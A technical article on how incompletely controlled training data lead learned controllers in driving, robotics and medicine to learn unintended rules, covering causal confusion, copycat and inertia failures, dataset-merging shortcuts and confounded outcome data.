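# Unexpected inferences from incompletely controlled training data in safety-critical control systems

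## Learned controllers and the role of their training data

A learned controller is a control system, or part of one, whose mapping from sensor readings to actions is fitted to data rather than written by a programmer. Engineers use or propose such controllers for road vehicles, aircraft, medical devices, power plants and industrial robots, where a wrong action can injure people. They turn to data mostly because nobody knows how to write adequate rules for inputs such as camera images. The training data then determine what the controller does, but its designers rarely know everything the data contain.

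In a recent example, *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading self-driving models on an ordinary turn at a junction. Four of the models planned a successful turn in 86 to 95 percent of cases on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from one moment of a recorded human drive. The same four models then drove through junctions in photorealistic simulators, where they passed between 9 and 68 percent of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for success was more lenient. A replay of the human drive passed 88 to 100 percent. In about nine of ten failed turns, the car hit no other vehicle but ran off the road, stalled or never took the turn.

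The recorded test contained only situations that a human driver had reached, with the car well placed and pointing the right way. A model that drives by itself makes small errors, and each error puts the car somewhere the human driver seldom was. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. The researchers do not claim to know exactly what in a model leaves the error uncorrected. But they also trained their own policy, partly on situations it had reached by its own driving, and it passed 9 to 15 percentage points fewer turns when they left those examples out.

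### Three ways to train a controller

In the most cautious design, the learned component is used only for perception. Developers train a network by supervised learning, giving it many images labelled with the right answer (for instance, "pedestrian") so that it learns to predict the labels for new images. A hand-written control law then determines whether to brake. Engineers can analyse that law by conventional means, but it will act on the network's output whether or not that output is correct.

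Behaviour cloning goes further by learning which action to take. It trains a policy, which maps observations to actions, to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. Most of the models in the junction test learned largely this way, from logs of human driving.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and training adjusts it by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The "data" here are the simulated experience and the reward formula, and both can be wrong. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a racing drone trained this way that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat the drone because its training did not carry over.

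The drone encountered a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those in operation, because someone had changed the track. In the junction test, the models' own actions caused the shift. This can happen to any controller that works in closed loop, where its actions change what it observes next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, distinguishes tests on recorded data, which score a policy on the states the expert visited, from closed-loop tests, which score it on the states its own actions lead to.

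Some scores computed from recorded data can still help predict closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for methods tested both on recorded data and in closed loop. Across seven methods, the distance between the planned and recorded paths showed no significant correlation with closed-loop performance. Across eight methods, NAVSIM's score, which penalises collisions and leaving the road, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance, though the two rankings differed in places. Those eight methods ranged from weak to strong, however. The four models in the junction test were within about three points of each other on the newer version of the NAVSIM score, which did not predict how differently they would turn.

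A newer design, the vision-language-action model, combines these methods. It is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns movements. Developers start with a network pretrained on a very large general collection of text and pictures, then train it further on driving or manipulation data. The broad pretraining did not by itself solve the problem above. AutoVLA, a model of this type in the test by Gao and colleagues, passed between 13 and 42 percent of the turns on the three simulators.

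### The data as specification

Conventional safety-critical software begins with written requirements. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes this process under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. Developers state what the system must do, refine that into high-level requirements for the software and then into low-level requirements that guide the coding, and keep links between the levels. An inspector can use these links to check which requirement a line of code serves. If it serves none, it may implement an unintended function, and the developers must justify or remove it.

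A neural network has no such line, because its behaviour lies in thousands to billions of numerical weights, which the training procedure set to reduce the error on the examples. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour emerges from training and not from "shall" statements, and that people cannot interpret the weights well enough to link them to requirements. Luettig and colleagues describe the dataset itself as taking the place of the low-level requirements.

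If the dataset is the specification, a gap in the data is a gap in the specification, and a coincidence in the data can act as an unintended requirement, which the network may then meet. Tracing the network back to this specification cannot rule out unintended functions, because the trace ends at a set of examples whose full content nobody has stated.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration uses "unintended behaviour" to mean a system's outputs when its inputs fall outside the operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. For learned controllers, it is better to define the phrase more broadly as any behaviour of the trained system that no requirement specifies, because several of the failures below occur on ordinary roads.

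Software engineers have a second defence, structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. The strictest common form is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the tests must make each condition in a decision both true and false, and must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For a program that brakes if an obstacle is within 20 metres and the speed is above 5 km/h, three tests suffice: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. If a programmer had left in a line that ignores orange obstacles, tests drawn from the requirements would probably never trigger it, because no requirement mentions orange. The coverage report would then show the line as unexercised.

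Coverage testing depends on code that runs only sometimes. A typical neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions whatever the camera shows, so a single test case can yield 100 percent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) found that MC/DC is either trivial or infeasible, depending on the function that each neuron applies to its inputs. A smooth function has no branches, so one test is enough, but with a branching function the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Coverage testing could therefore miss a learned habit of ignoring orange obstacles, because every test might exercise the weights that produce it.

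Researchers have proposed substitutes that count neuron activations instead of lines of code. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes these as more likely than other measures to enter certification, because they resemble the established ones. The resemblance seems mostly superficial. Luettig and colleagues cite studies in which covering neurons did not cover behaviour the way covering lines of code does. Low neuron coverage may still show that a test set is thin, but high coverage is little evidence of which rule the network learned.

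### Several rules, one dataset

Examples specify a controller loosely, and a small calculation shows how loosely. Suppose a car should steer towards the centre of its lane. The camera image gives the position of that centre as *x*, and the navigation route gives it as *r*. In every training example the two agree. Then the rule

target = *w*·*x* + (1 − *w*)·*r*

fits the data perfectly for any value of *w*. At *w* = 1 the car follows the road it sees, and at *w* = 0 it follows the map. Test examples from the same recordings cannot separate these rules, since *x* equals *r* there as well. In use, a route that is off by some distance moves the car's target by (1 − *w*) times that distance.

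Gao and colleagues saw something similar when they gave their policy extra training on examples in which they had pushed the car off its line, labelled with the path back. The policy learned to correct such pushes, but its corrections came to depend on the route. Displacing the route by 1.75 metres moved the planned path by about two thirds of a metre (0.38 of the shift), twice as far as for a comparison policy with equally long training. One of the simulators supplies a route that lies metres off the lane at corners. Of 12 turns there that the policy had driven cleanly before the extra training, it drove only 2 cleanly afterwards. When the researchers substituted a route that followed the lane accurately, it drove 11 cleanly. Twelve turns is a small sample, but recovering nearly all of them by changing only the route is good evidence that the route was responsible.

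This problem is generally called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many distinct models that perform equally well on held-out data, which is data of the same kind that the developers kept out of training. A process that selects models only by this performance returns an arbitrary one of them. Choices that don't change the test score can then have large effects in use. The problem also occurs outside vehicles. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, lists medical imaging and clinical prediction among the fields where purpose-built stress tests have exposed it.

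An older driving result shows that very different rules can perform equally well on the same data. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a planner that used no cameras, only the car's speed, acceleration, heading and a driving command. On nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, its planned path missed the human one by 0.35 metres on average, compared with 0.37 and 0.46 for two of the best camera-based systems of the time. Nearly three quarters of the dataset (73.9 percent) is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually right. When the researchers blanked the cameras of one of the camera-based systems, its plans barely changed. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, its plans became absurd.

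A planner closely related to the camera-free one did poorly in *DriveE2E* (2025), which uses more varied and difficult traffic. It missed the recorded path by 8.36 metres on average and completed 1 percent of its closed-loop drives, against 47 percent for the best system. Recordings can therefore be used to tell the two rules apart, but only if they include enough situations in which the rules differ; adding more straight road would not have helped.

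### Four kinds of incompletely controlled data

The most obvious fault in a training dataset is missing situations. Completeness means that the dataset covers every relevant part of the operational design domain, and representativeness means that situations appear in it in the same proportions as the system will meet them. The two can conflict, because a representative sample of ordinary driving contains very few emergencies. Completeness is also hard to check for images. The National Academies report observes that every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel, so it is unclear what it means for the data to "cover" a new one.

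Even training data that covers every situation can contain a coincidental correlation between the right action and something irrelevant. A controller can then learn a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data because of that correlation and fails when the correlation no longer holds. The car that steers by an inaccurate route is one example. Another is causal confusion, in which a policy trained to imitate an expert relies on a correlate or an effect of the expert's action as if it were the cause.

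In other datasets the labels or rewards represent the wrong goal, so a controller that learns them perfectly still behaves wrongly. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found a clear example in a test score, the passenger comfort measure in Bench2Drive, a popular closed-loop driving benchmark. Across eight models, this measure correlated at 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. A corrected version based on distance travelled cut the correlation to 0.06. Nobody has reported training a car on the faulty score, but reinforcement learning on such a reward would favour a car that does not move, and the high reward would make the training look successful.

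Training data may also be of unknown origin. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee, says that companies often collect training data as a side effect of ordinary business, outside the setting in which the system will work (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). Vision-language-action models make this problem worse because they inherit an internet-scale collection of data that the controller's builders did not assemble and usually cannot inspect. Unknown origin need not cause a failure by itself, but it leaves an engineer unable to tell whether the data have any of the other faults.

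### The reliability gap

Even without these faults, learned components fall far short of what safety engineers expect. Frueh quotes George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, as saying that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent performance, whereas in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹", or one in a billion. Taken at face value, these error rates differ by a factor of 30 to 50 million.

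The comparison is rough because image recognition accuracy is measured per image, while aircraft engineers set the permitted probability of failure per flight hour. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, and a system with 95 percent accuracy would misread 1,800 of them. But a single misread image seldom causes an accident, and later images may correct it. Adjusting for these differences seems unlikely to close a gap this large. The committee's report calls the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

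Unintended rules make an average accuracy figure even more misleading. A system can often average out random errors, but errors from a shortcut cluster wherever the correlation fails, so a controller that is right 97 percent of the time may be wrong at the same junction every day. Dietterich similarly describes machine learning as having focused mostly on average accuracy, and safety engineering on the worst case.

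The committee therefore wants engineers to design the whole system to tolerate mistakes by its learned parts. For example, they can add a run-time monitor, a separate component that checks inputs or outputs during operation and can hand control to a simpler fallback. Whoever approves the system then needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a learned controller, much of that evidence must be about the data.

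## Finding cues that only happened to accompany the right action

Coincidental correlations are a good place to start checking the data, because ordinary test scores tend to hide them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driver who brakes for a pedestrian while a camera inside the car records both the road and a dashboard brake indicator, which lights up when the driver presses the pedal. A policy cloned from such recordings may learn to brake when the light is on.

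"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes a hypothetical case in which two networks of identical design learn to drive from camera images, one with the dashboard visible and the other with it masked. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake only when the brake light on the dashboard is on, and because that light comes on only when the car brakes, the network never starts braking. This error is called causal confusion: the network treats an effect of braking as its cause, and it makes this mistake because it has the extra information from the dashboard.

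### Why copying the last action scores so well

The brake light shows what the driver did a moment ago, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing. In a 200-frame recording where the driver brakes once, for 20 frames in the middle, the rule "repeat the last action" is wrong only on the first braking frame and the first frame after the driver releases the pedal. That makes it 99 percent accurate.

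A policy that does respond to the pedestrian might brake two frames later than this driver did and release the brake two frames later (each delay is a fifth of a second at ten frames per second). This policy is wrong on four frames and scores 98 percent, so a developer who chooses by accuracy will choose the copier. A faster camera widens the gap. At twice the frame rate, the copier still misses only two frames, now out of 400 (99.5 percent), while the other policy misses eight and stays at 98 percent.

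In closed loop, the last action is the policy's own, so the copier never brakes if it starts with the brake off, whatever is in the road, and never releases the brake if it starts with the brake on. The 99 percent score does not reflect this failure because a human driver supplied the last action in every recorded frame. Researchers often call this version of causal confusion the copycat problem.

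### Conditioning and intervening

De Haan and colleagues describe the problem in terms of causes. At each moment, the policy observes many variables, and the expert takes an action. Some of these variables, such as the pedestrian, influence the action, while the rest, such as the light, are nuisance variables.

A nuisance variable can still correlate with the action through a confounder, a common cause of both. Here the confounder is the previous observation together with the previous action. The pedestrian was there a moment ago, so the driver braked, which switched on the light. The pedestrian is usually still there, so the driver is still braking. The light and the present braking are therefore correlated, although neither causes the other.

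Conditioning on the light and intervening on it give different results. Conditioning means counting how often the driver brakes in the recorded frames where the light is on. This gives P(brake | light on), which is close to 1. Intervening means switching the light on by hand and measuring how often the driver brakes, written P(brake | do(light on)). The driver then brakes no more often than usual, because the pedal no longer controls the light.

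Behaviour cloning estimates the first quantity. This does little harm in ordinary prediction, where the test data contain the same coincidences as the training data. But a closed-loop controller produces its own previous actions, so the relation between the light and the right action changes as soon as it takes over. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise separates how the expert's action would change if someone set the state from how the learned policy would behave where a different process generates the data. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner whose actions match the expert's under every intervention must have identified the true causes of the expert's actions.

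Statistical analysis of the recordings can fail to distinguish those causes from cues that only accompany the right action. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, a small simulated task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They added the previous action to the two variables that the expert really used, and measured how much information each variable gave about the expert's next action. The previous action gave 0.654 bits, nearly as much as one true cause (0.707) and more than the other (0.377).

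The standard remedy is to measure how much information each variable adds once the confounder is known. All three values then fell almost to zero, at 0.013 and 0.019 bits for the true causes and 0.027 bits for the false one. Taken literally, these results would mean that none of the variables is a cause. But in this simulator, the previous state and action completely determine the present state, so the present state adds no information once they are known.

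Physical systems are noisier, and passive analysis may do better there. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) used a test of whether the past of one variable helps to predict another. The test identified two of 128 learned image variables as causes of the driver's speed, and the resulting policy had markedly fewer failures in simulation. But the test is valid only if the analyst observes every variable that might influence the speed. That is hard to establish for a camera on a street, so the variables it identifies are best treated as possible causes.

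### What the early experiments found

To test whether the fault occurs in trained policies, de Haan and colleagues added a nuisance variable to five standard tasks: MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated hopping robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the "confounded" version, the policy also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number in a corner of the screen. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper, and the game screens were unchanged. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise identical.

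All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, the original policies approached the expert's score. The confounded policies either needed many more demonstrations to do so or failed completely. In Pong, the confounded policy had lower held-out error than the original but earned lower rewards when it played.

The researchers added the bad cue themselves, so these tests show that the fault can happen but not that it happens often. For evidence from driving, they reproduce results from Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from overhead images. One policy also received the car's recent positions.

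| Policy | Validation perplexity (lower is better) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the recorded actions. (A true perplexity cannot be below 1, so these figures are probably its logarithm, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The policy with history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. The collision counts vary so much that they are weak evidence by themselves, but the distance and intervention figures also show it driving worse. The pattern appeared even though the demonstrations included deliberate disturbances meant to teach recovery from errors.

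Nobody in that study intervened on the history, so the diagnosis is inferred from the pattern of results. That pattern is fairly distinctive, though, and de Haan and colleagues cite two other driving projects in which adding history also made cloned policies worse.

### Cars that stay stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes a related failure in a policy that received one camera image and the car's speed. When a car in the recordings is stopped at a red light, it nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so low speed predicts no acceleration. The cloned policy learned this correlation and, as a result, stopped too often and then had trouble starting again, which the researchers call the inertia problem.

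The speed input can't be masked the way the dashboard can, because a single image does not show how fast the car is moving, and without the speed the policy cannot learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. The researchers instead kept the input and also trained the network to predict the speed from the image, which made it more likely to use visual evidence. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets but only from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic, where some cars still remained stopped.

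Inertia can be measured directly. Codevilla and colleagues counted a drive as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without trying to use the throttle, for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. Samsami and colleagues required at least 15 seconds at almost zero speed, so their published rates are not comparable. Samsami and colleagues also warn that a developer can lower the inertia rate by making the car use the throttle more, which tends to cause collisions. Comparing policies therefore requires both the inertia rate and the collision rate.

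### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still report this fault in current end-to-end driving systems, which use one trained model to turn sensor data into a planned path. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) traces it partly to the usual architecture, which gives the planning module the car's speed and acceleration directly. During training, the module can learn to predict the path from these while making little use of the scene. A design that processes the scene and the car's motion separately relied less on the motion. This fits the earlier result in which a planner without cameras matched camera-based systems on mostly straight roads.

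*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) traces the problem to the human paths used as training targets, which contain movements that nothing in the scene explains. When trained with more guidance from what its perception component detects, a standard architecture completed 48.64 percent of the closed-loop routes in Bench2Drive, which the paper reports as well ahead of earlier methods.

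The paper attributes the usual drop in performance between recorded tests and closed-loop driving to causal confusion, which is probably too simple. Small uncorrected errors, as in the junction test, can cause the same drop even in a policy that relies on the right causes.

Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, tried to isolate copying by changing where the car should go. They trained a planner on about 487,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains recordings of real traffic. In each of 3,888 test scenes, the planner was given one second of recorded motion and then drove by itself among simulated cars. It came within two metres of the human driver's destination in 51 percent of the scenes. Replaying the human's path in the same simulated traffic did so in only 82 percent, mostly because the other cars no longer behaved as they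 had in the recordings.

The researchers then kept the same opening second and chose other destinations that the road allowed, such as one that required a left turn where the human had gone straight. The planner reached 20.6 percent of the destinations over about 9,100 such cases.

This figure overstates the problem. The planner predicts six possible paths from the recent motion and the map, and normally follows the most probable one, so it could not take the new destination into account. When the researchers had it follow the path that ended nearest the destination, it reached 30.8 percent. Some of the remaining drop must come from harder routes, since Zhou and colleagues describe the new set as more difficult than the original. Still, the planner seems likely to have learned the usual continuation of each opening much better than the alternatives. In most of the additional failures, the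 car stayed on the road and did not crash, but never reached its destination.

There is little sign so far that models that use language do better, even though they can state a reason for an action. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) says it is still unclear whether such models get their better closed-loop scores from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts through the language. It cites CausalDriveBench, a benchmark on which driving models' accuracy in answering causal questions was uncorrelated with the accuracy of their planned paths. A model that correctly explains that drivers brake for pedestrians may still brake for some other reason.

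### Shortcuts created by merging datasets

So far the misleading cue has come from the controller's own recent motion, but it can also come from how people arranged the recording. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands beside the cup. The robot may learn to go to a spot next to the bowl, in which case it cannot make coffee once someone puts the bowl away.

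Merging datasets can produce this kind of coincidence even if each dataset is sound. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied Open X-Embodiment (OXE), the largest open collection of robot demonstrations, with over a million recorded episodes. Different groups collected its parts independently, with their own rooms, cameras and tasks. In a simulator, the researchers told three policies trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently went to pick up a drinks can, a task found only in another part.

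The paper divides what the robot observes into two groups of factors. Task-relevant factors, *u*, such as the object's position and the instruction, causally influence the right action. Task-irrelevant factors, *v*, such as the camera's viewpoint and the background, do not. A shortcut becomes available when *u* and *v* are not independent in the training data.

The strength of this dependence can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose two laboratories contribute equal amounts of data and have no objects or viewpoints in common, and that *u* and *v* vary independently within each laboratory. Entropy, *H*, measures a factor's variety in bits. A factor that never changes has 0 bits, one with two equally likely values has 1, and one with four equally likely values has 2. Mutual information, *I*, is the number of bits of information that knowing one factor provides about another.

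In the merged data, the entropy of *u* is the average of its entropies in the two laboratories, plus one bit for which laboratory an example came from:

*H*(*u*) = (*H*(*u*₁) + *H*(*u*₂)) / 2 + 1

The same holds for *v*. The viewpoint identifies the laboratory, which is worth exactly one bit of information about the object. It reveals nothing more, because the two factors are independent within each laboratory. So *I*(*u*, *v*) = 1. The normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (each factor determines the other), is then

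2*I* / (*H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*)) = 2 / (*C*/2 + 2) = 4 / (*C* + 4)

where *C* is the sum of the four entropies within the laboratories. If each laboratory has one task and one viewpoint, *C* is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task completely. With four equally likely values of each factor in each laboratory, *C* is 8 and the result is 0.33. With sixteen values, *C* is 16 and the result is 0.2.

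Adding objects and viewpoints within each laboratory helps, but with diminishing returns, and it never removes the one bit of information that viewpoint and task share. The viewpoint still identifies the laboratory, which rules out half of the tasks. Only overlap between the laboratories can remove that bit.

Xing and colleagues also derive an upper bound for overlapping datasets, which falls to zero when every value occurs in both. This is too optimistic as stated, because the proof works only if the shared values are equally common in both. Suppose both laboratories film spoons and cans with both cameras, but the first has spoons in 99 percent of its episodes and camera A in 99 percent, while the second has cans and camera B in the same proportions. Every value occurs in both laboratories, so the bound is zero, yet 98 percent of the merged episodes pair camera A with a spoon or camera B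 with a can. A dataset with only a few overlapping examples would therefore pass a check for overlap with the shortcut almost intact.

The parts of the real collection, OXE, overlap very little in any respect. Of its 182,158 distinct tasks, only 165 occur in more than one part. Some parts are also fragmented internally. In one, the background changed as people moved about the laboratory, and the robot's tasks changed over the same period, so the background became a cue to the task. In another, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so it did not become a cue.

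Xing and colleagues suggest that when several shortcuts are available, a network learns the one whose values differ most across the training data. In a linear model that starts with all its weights at zero, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to how strongly its input varies together with the action. Doubling the distance between the two laboratories' viewpoints therefore makes the viewpoint's weight grow about twice as fast at first. In OXE, images from different parts of the dataset differ much more than the instructions do, which would explain why the policies followed the scene and ignored the words. The calculation for a very small network supports this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis for large networks.

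### The LIBERO experiments

Xing and colleagues tested the account in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, on ten tasks that involve putting a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts and in the matching instruction. They built two sub-datasets, each with its own starting positions and range of camera viewpoints, and used 200 demonstrations per task. They then tested the policies with positions from one sub-dataset and viewpoints from the other.

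The researchers trained three policies: Diffusion Policy, which uses only images, and two vision-language-action models, MiniVLA and π0. π0 had already been extensively pretrained on robot data. At first, all three had zero success on the swapped combinations. Success rose above zero when the researchers widened the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset or moved the two ranges closer together. The policies stopped using the shortcut before they learned to do the task properly, so a repair can have an effect even while the success rate is still zero. More starting positions helped the two models that receive instructions but not Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it had no instruction indicating which object mattered.

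One experiment increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and MiniVLA's success on the swapped combinations fell to zero. The formula above explains the drop. With ten equally common tasks, the normalised mutual information rises from 0.46 with one viewpoint per sub-dataset to 1 with one viewpoint per task. A report that only counted viewpoints would have recorded this change as a fivefold improvement.

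The fault also appeared on a physical arm. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all filmed from the left, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. When the researchers swapped the cameras, the robot succeeded in only 20 percent of trials. Human raters scored each trial from 0 (no shortcut) to 1 (clear shortcut), and the average was 0.6. These numbers are rough because each condition had only ten trials, but they show that extensive pretraining had not kept the model from learning a coincidence in 40 new examples.

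### How to recognise the fault

The most useful test is to train the same network on the same demonstrations with and without the suspect input, then compare held-out error and closed-loop driving performance. If the input is useful, adding it should improve both. If it merely leads the network to memorise its examples, adding it should make both worse. In causal confusion, adding the input makes the driving worse, but held-out error stays the same or improves.

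One training run of each version is not enough to show that an input made the difference. Codevilla and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. One hit other vehicles more often, and the other tended to stop for no reason. From twelve runs, they estimated that the seed alone could change the success rate by up to 42 percent in dense traffic. If two versions are trained once each and their success rates differ by less than that, the difference may have nothing to do with the input.

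The closed-loop score must also penalise the failure being tested for. Bench2Drive's comfort measure, the faulty score described in *Comfortably Stuck*, would reward a car with the inertia problem. Completed routes, collisions and time at a standstill are safer to compare.

Comparing two different systems is less informative than removing an input from one. In *DriveE2E*, the planner VAD came closest to the recorded human paths, and another, UniAD, drove best in closed loop. Both did well on both tests, and small changes of rank like this are common among systems that differ in many ways.

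Some inputs can't be removed, either because the controller needs them, as with speed, or because nobody has noticed them in the image. A tester can instead change one thing in the input, keep the rest the same and check whether the action changes when it shouldn't. Perturbation benchmarks are based on this idea. De Haan and colleagues automate a related search by training a single policy that can use any of many possible sets of causes, then choosing among the sets by running the policy or asking the expert.

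### Whether larger datasets cure it

More demonstrations plausibly help, because most coincidences break down sooner or later and a large enough dataset will include the exceptions. In the braking example, copying the last action fails on two frames per episode, so ten thousand episodes contain 20,000 such frames. A network can get all of them right only by using something other than the last action. Some of the confounded policies that de Haan and colleagues trained caught up when given many more demonstrations.

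But the exceptions are still only 1 percent of the frames, so fitting them does little to reduce the average error that training minimises. Codevilla and colleagues tested the claim by training policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving. The 10-hour policies did best in most conditions, particularly in dense traffic and in new towns or weather. The share of drives that failed through inertia rose with the amount of data.

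That experiment is a limited guide to present systems. All 100 hours came from a single simulated town with 2.9 kilometres of road, where a program drove in much the same way throughout. The networks were also small by current standards. The researchers attribute the result to a lack of diversity, since the additional hours contained mostly more of the same. A fleet recording in many cities would collect more exceptions per hour. But the newer results suggest that scale alone has not been enough, since the planner tested by Zhou and colleagues had learned from 487,000 real scenes and OXE has more than a million episodes.

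When merged datasets have no overlap, increasing their size does not help at all. The formula 4/(*C* + 4) does not include the number of demonstrations, so a thousand times as many episodes from the same two laboratories would not change the result. On the physical arm, removing the shortcut took a different kind of data, namely demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. For each suspected cue, the developer should therefore know how many training examples have the cue without its usual action, or the action without the cue. If there are none, collecting more data in the same way will not help.

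## Finding faults in labels, rewards and recorded outcomes

Unlike behaviour cloning, some training methods favour the actions that the records associate with good outcomes. They don't need a perfect expert, but they can favour the wrong actions when the records omit why people acted as they did.

### When the reason for an action is missing

Suppose doctors at a hospital gave 200 patients either a high or a low dose of a drug. Severe cases mostly got the high dose, and mild cases mostly got the low dose.

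| Patients | Deaths on high dose | Deaths on low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The high dose is better in both groups. But if nobody recorded severity, a learner has only the bottom row and will choose the low dose. Severity is a confounder because doctors gave the high dose to patients who were already more likely to die, which makes that dose look dangerous.

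We can find how many patients would die if everyone received the same dose by applying that dose's death rate in each group to all 100 patients in the group. The high dose would lead to 40 + 5 = 45 deaths, and the low dose to 60 + 10 = 70. The doctors' mix of doses led to 53. The learner would therefore predict 40 deaths (20 percent of 200) from its policy of giving everyone the low dose, but that policy would cause 70. The percentages would be the same with ten thousand times as many patients. They would also be the same in held-out patients, because the same doctors treated them for the same reasons.

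Cloning the doctors also works badly on these records. The doctors gave each dose to half of the patients, so a policy that cannot observe severity can match them only by choosing a dose at random. That would lead to about 57 deaths, slightly more than under the doctors.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes influences that the expert saw but the imitator cannot, such as severity, from disturbances hidden from both, such as wind. When the expert acted on something unrecorded, an imitator can at best match the expert's average action given the recorded history. That history may contain clues to the missing reason, but without further assumptions the recordings do not generally determine the expert's rule.

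### The pneumonia model

The best-known real case involves a predictor rather than a controller. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large US project in the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

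The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the project's purpose was to identify patients who would be in danger without hospital care, and asthmatics are at much higher risk without it. A hospital that followed the rule would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

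A neural network had been the most accurate model. On one dataset, its AUC (the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor) was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the asthma rule too. They could have corrected that, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned, so they chose logistic regression to use with patients.

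Caruana and colleagues later trained a model on 14,199 patients from the project. It calculates risk by adding values read from graphs, mostly one for each input. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they compared, with an AUC of 0.857. It learned the asthma rule again, but an expert could see the asthma graph and remove or redraw it. Finding one confounded variable is a reason to look for others. The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, perhaps because those patients receive care earlier. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s researchers did not know about the chest pain pattern because their rule-based system had produced no rule about it.

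### Learning to treat sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to recommend doses.

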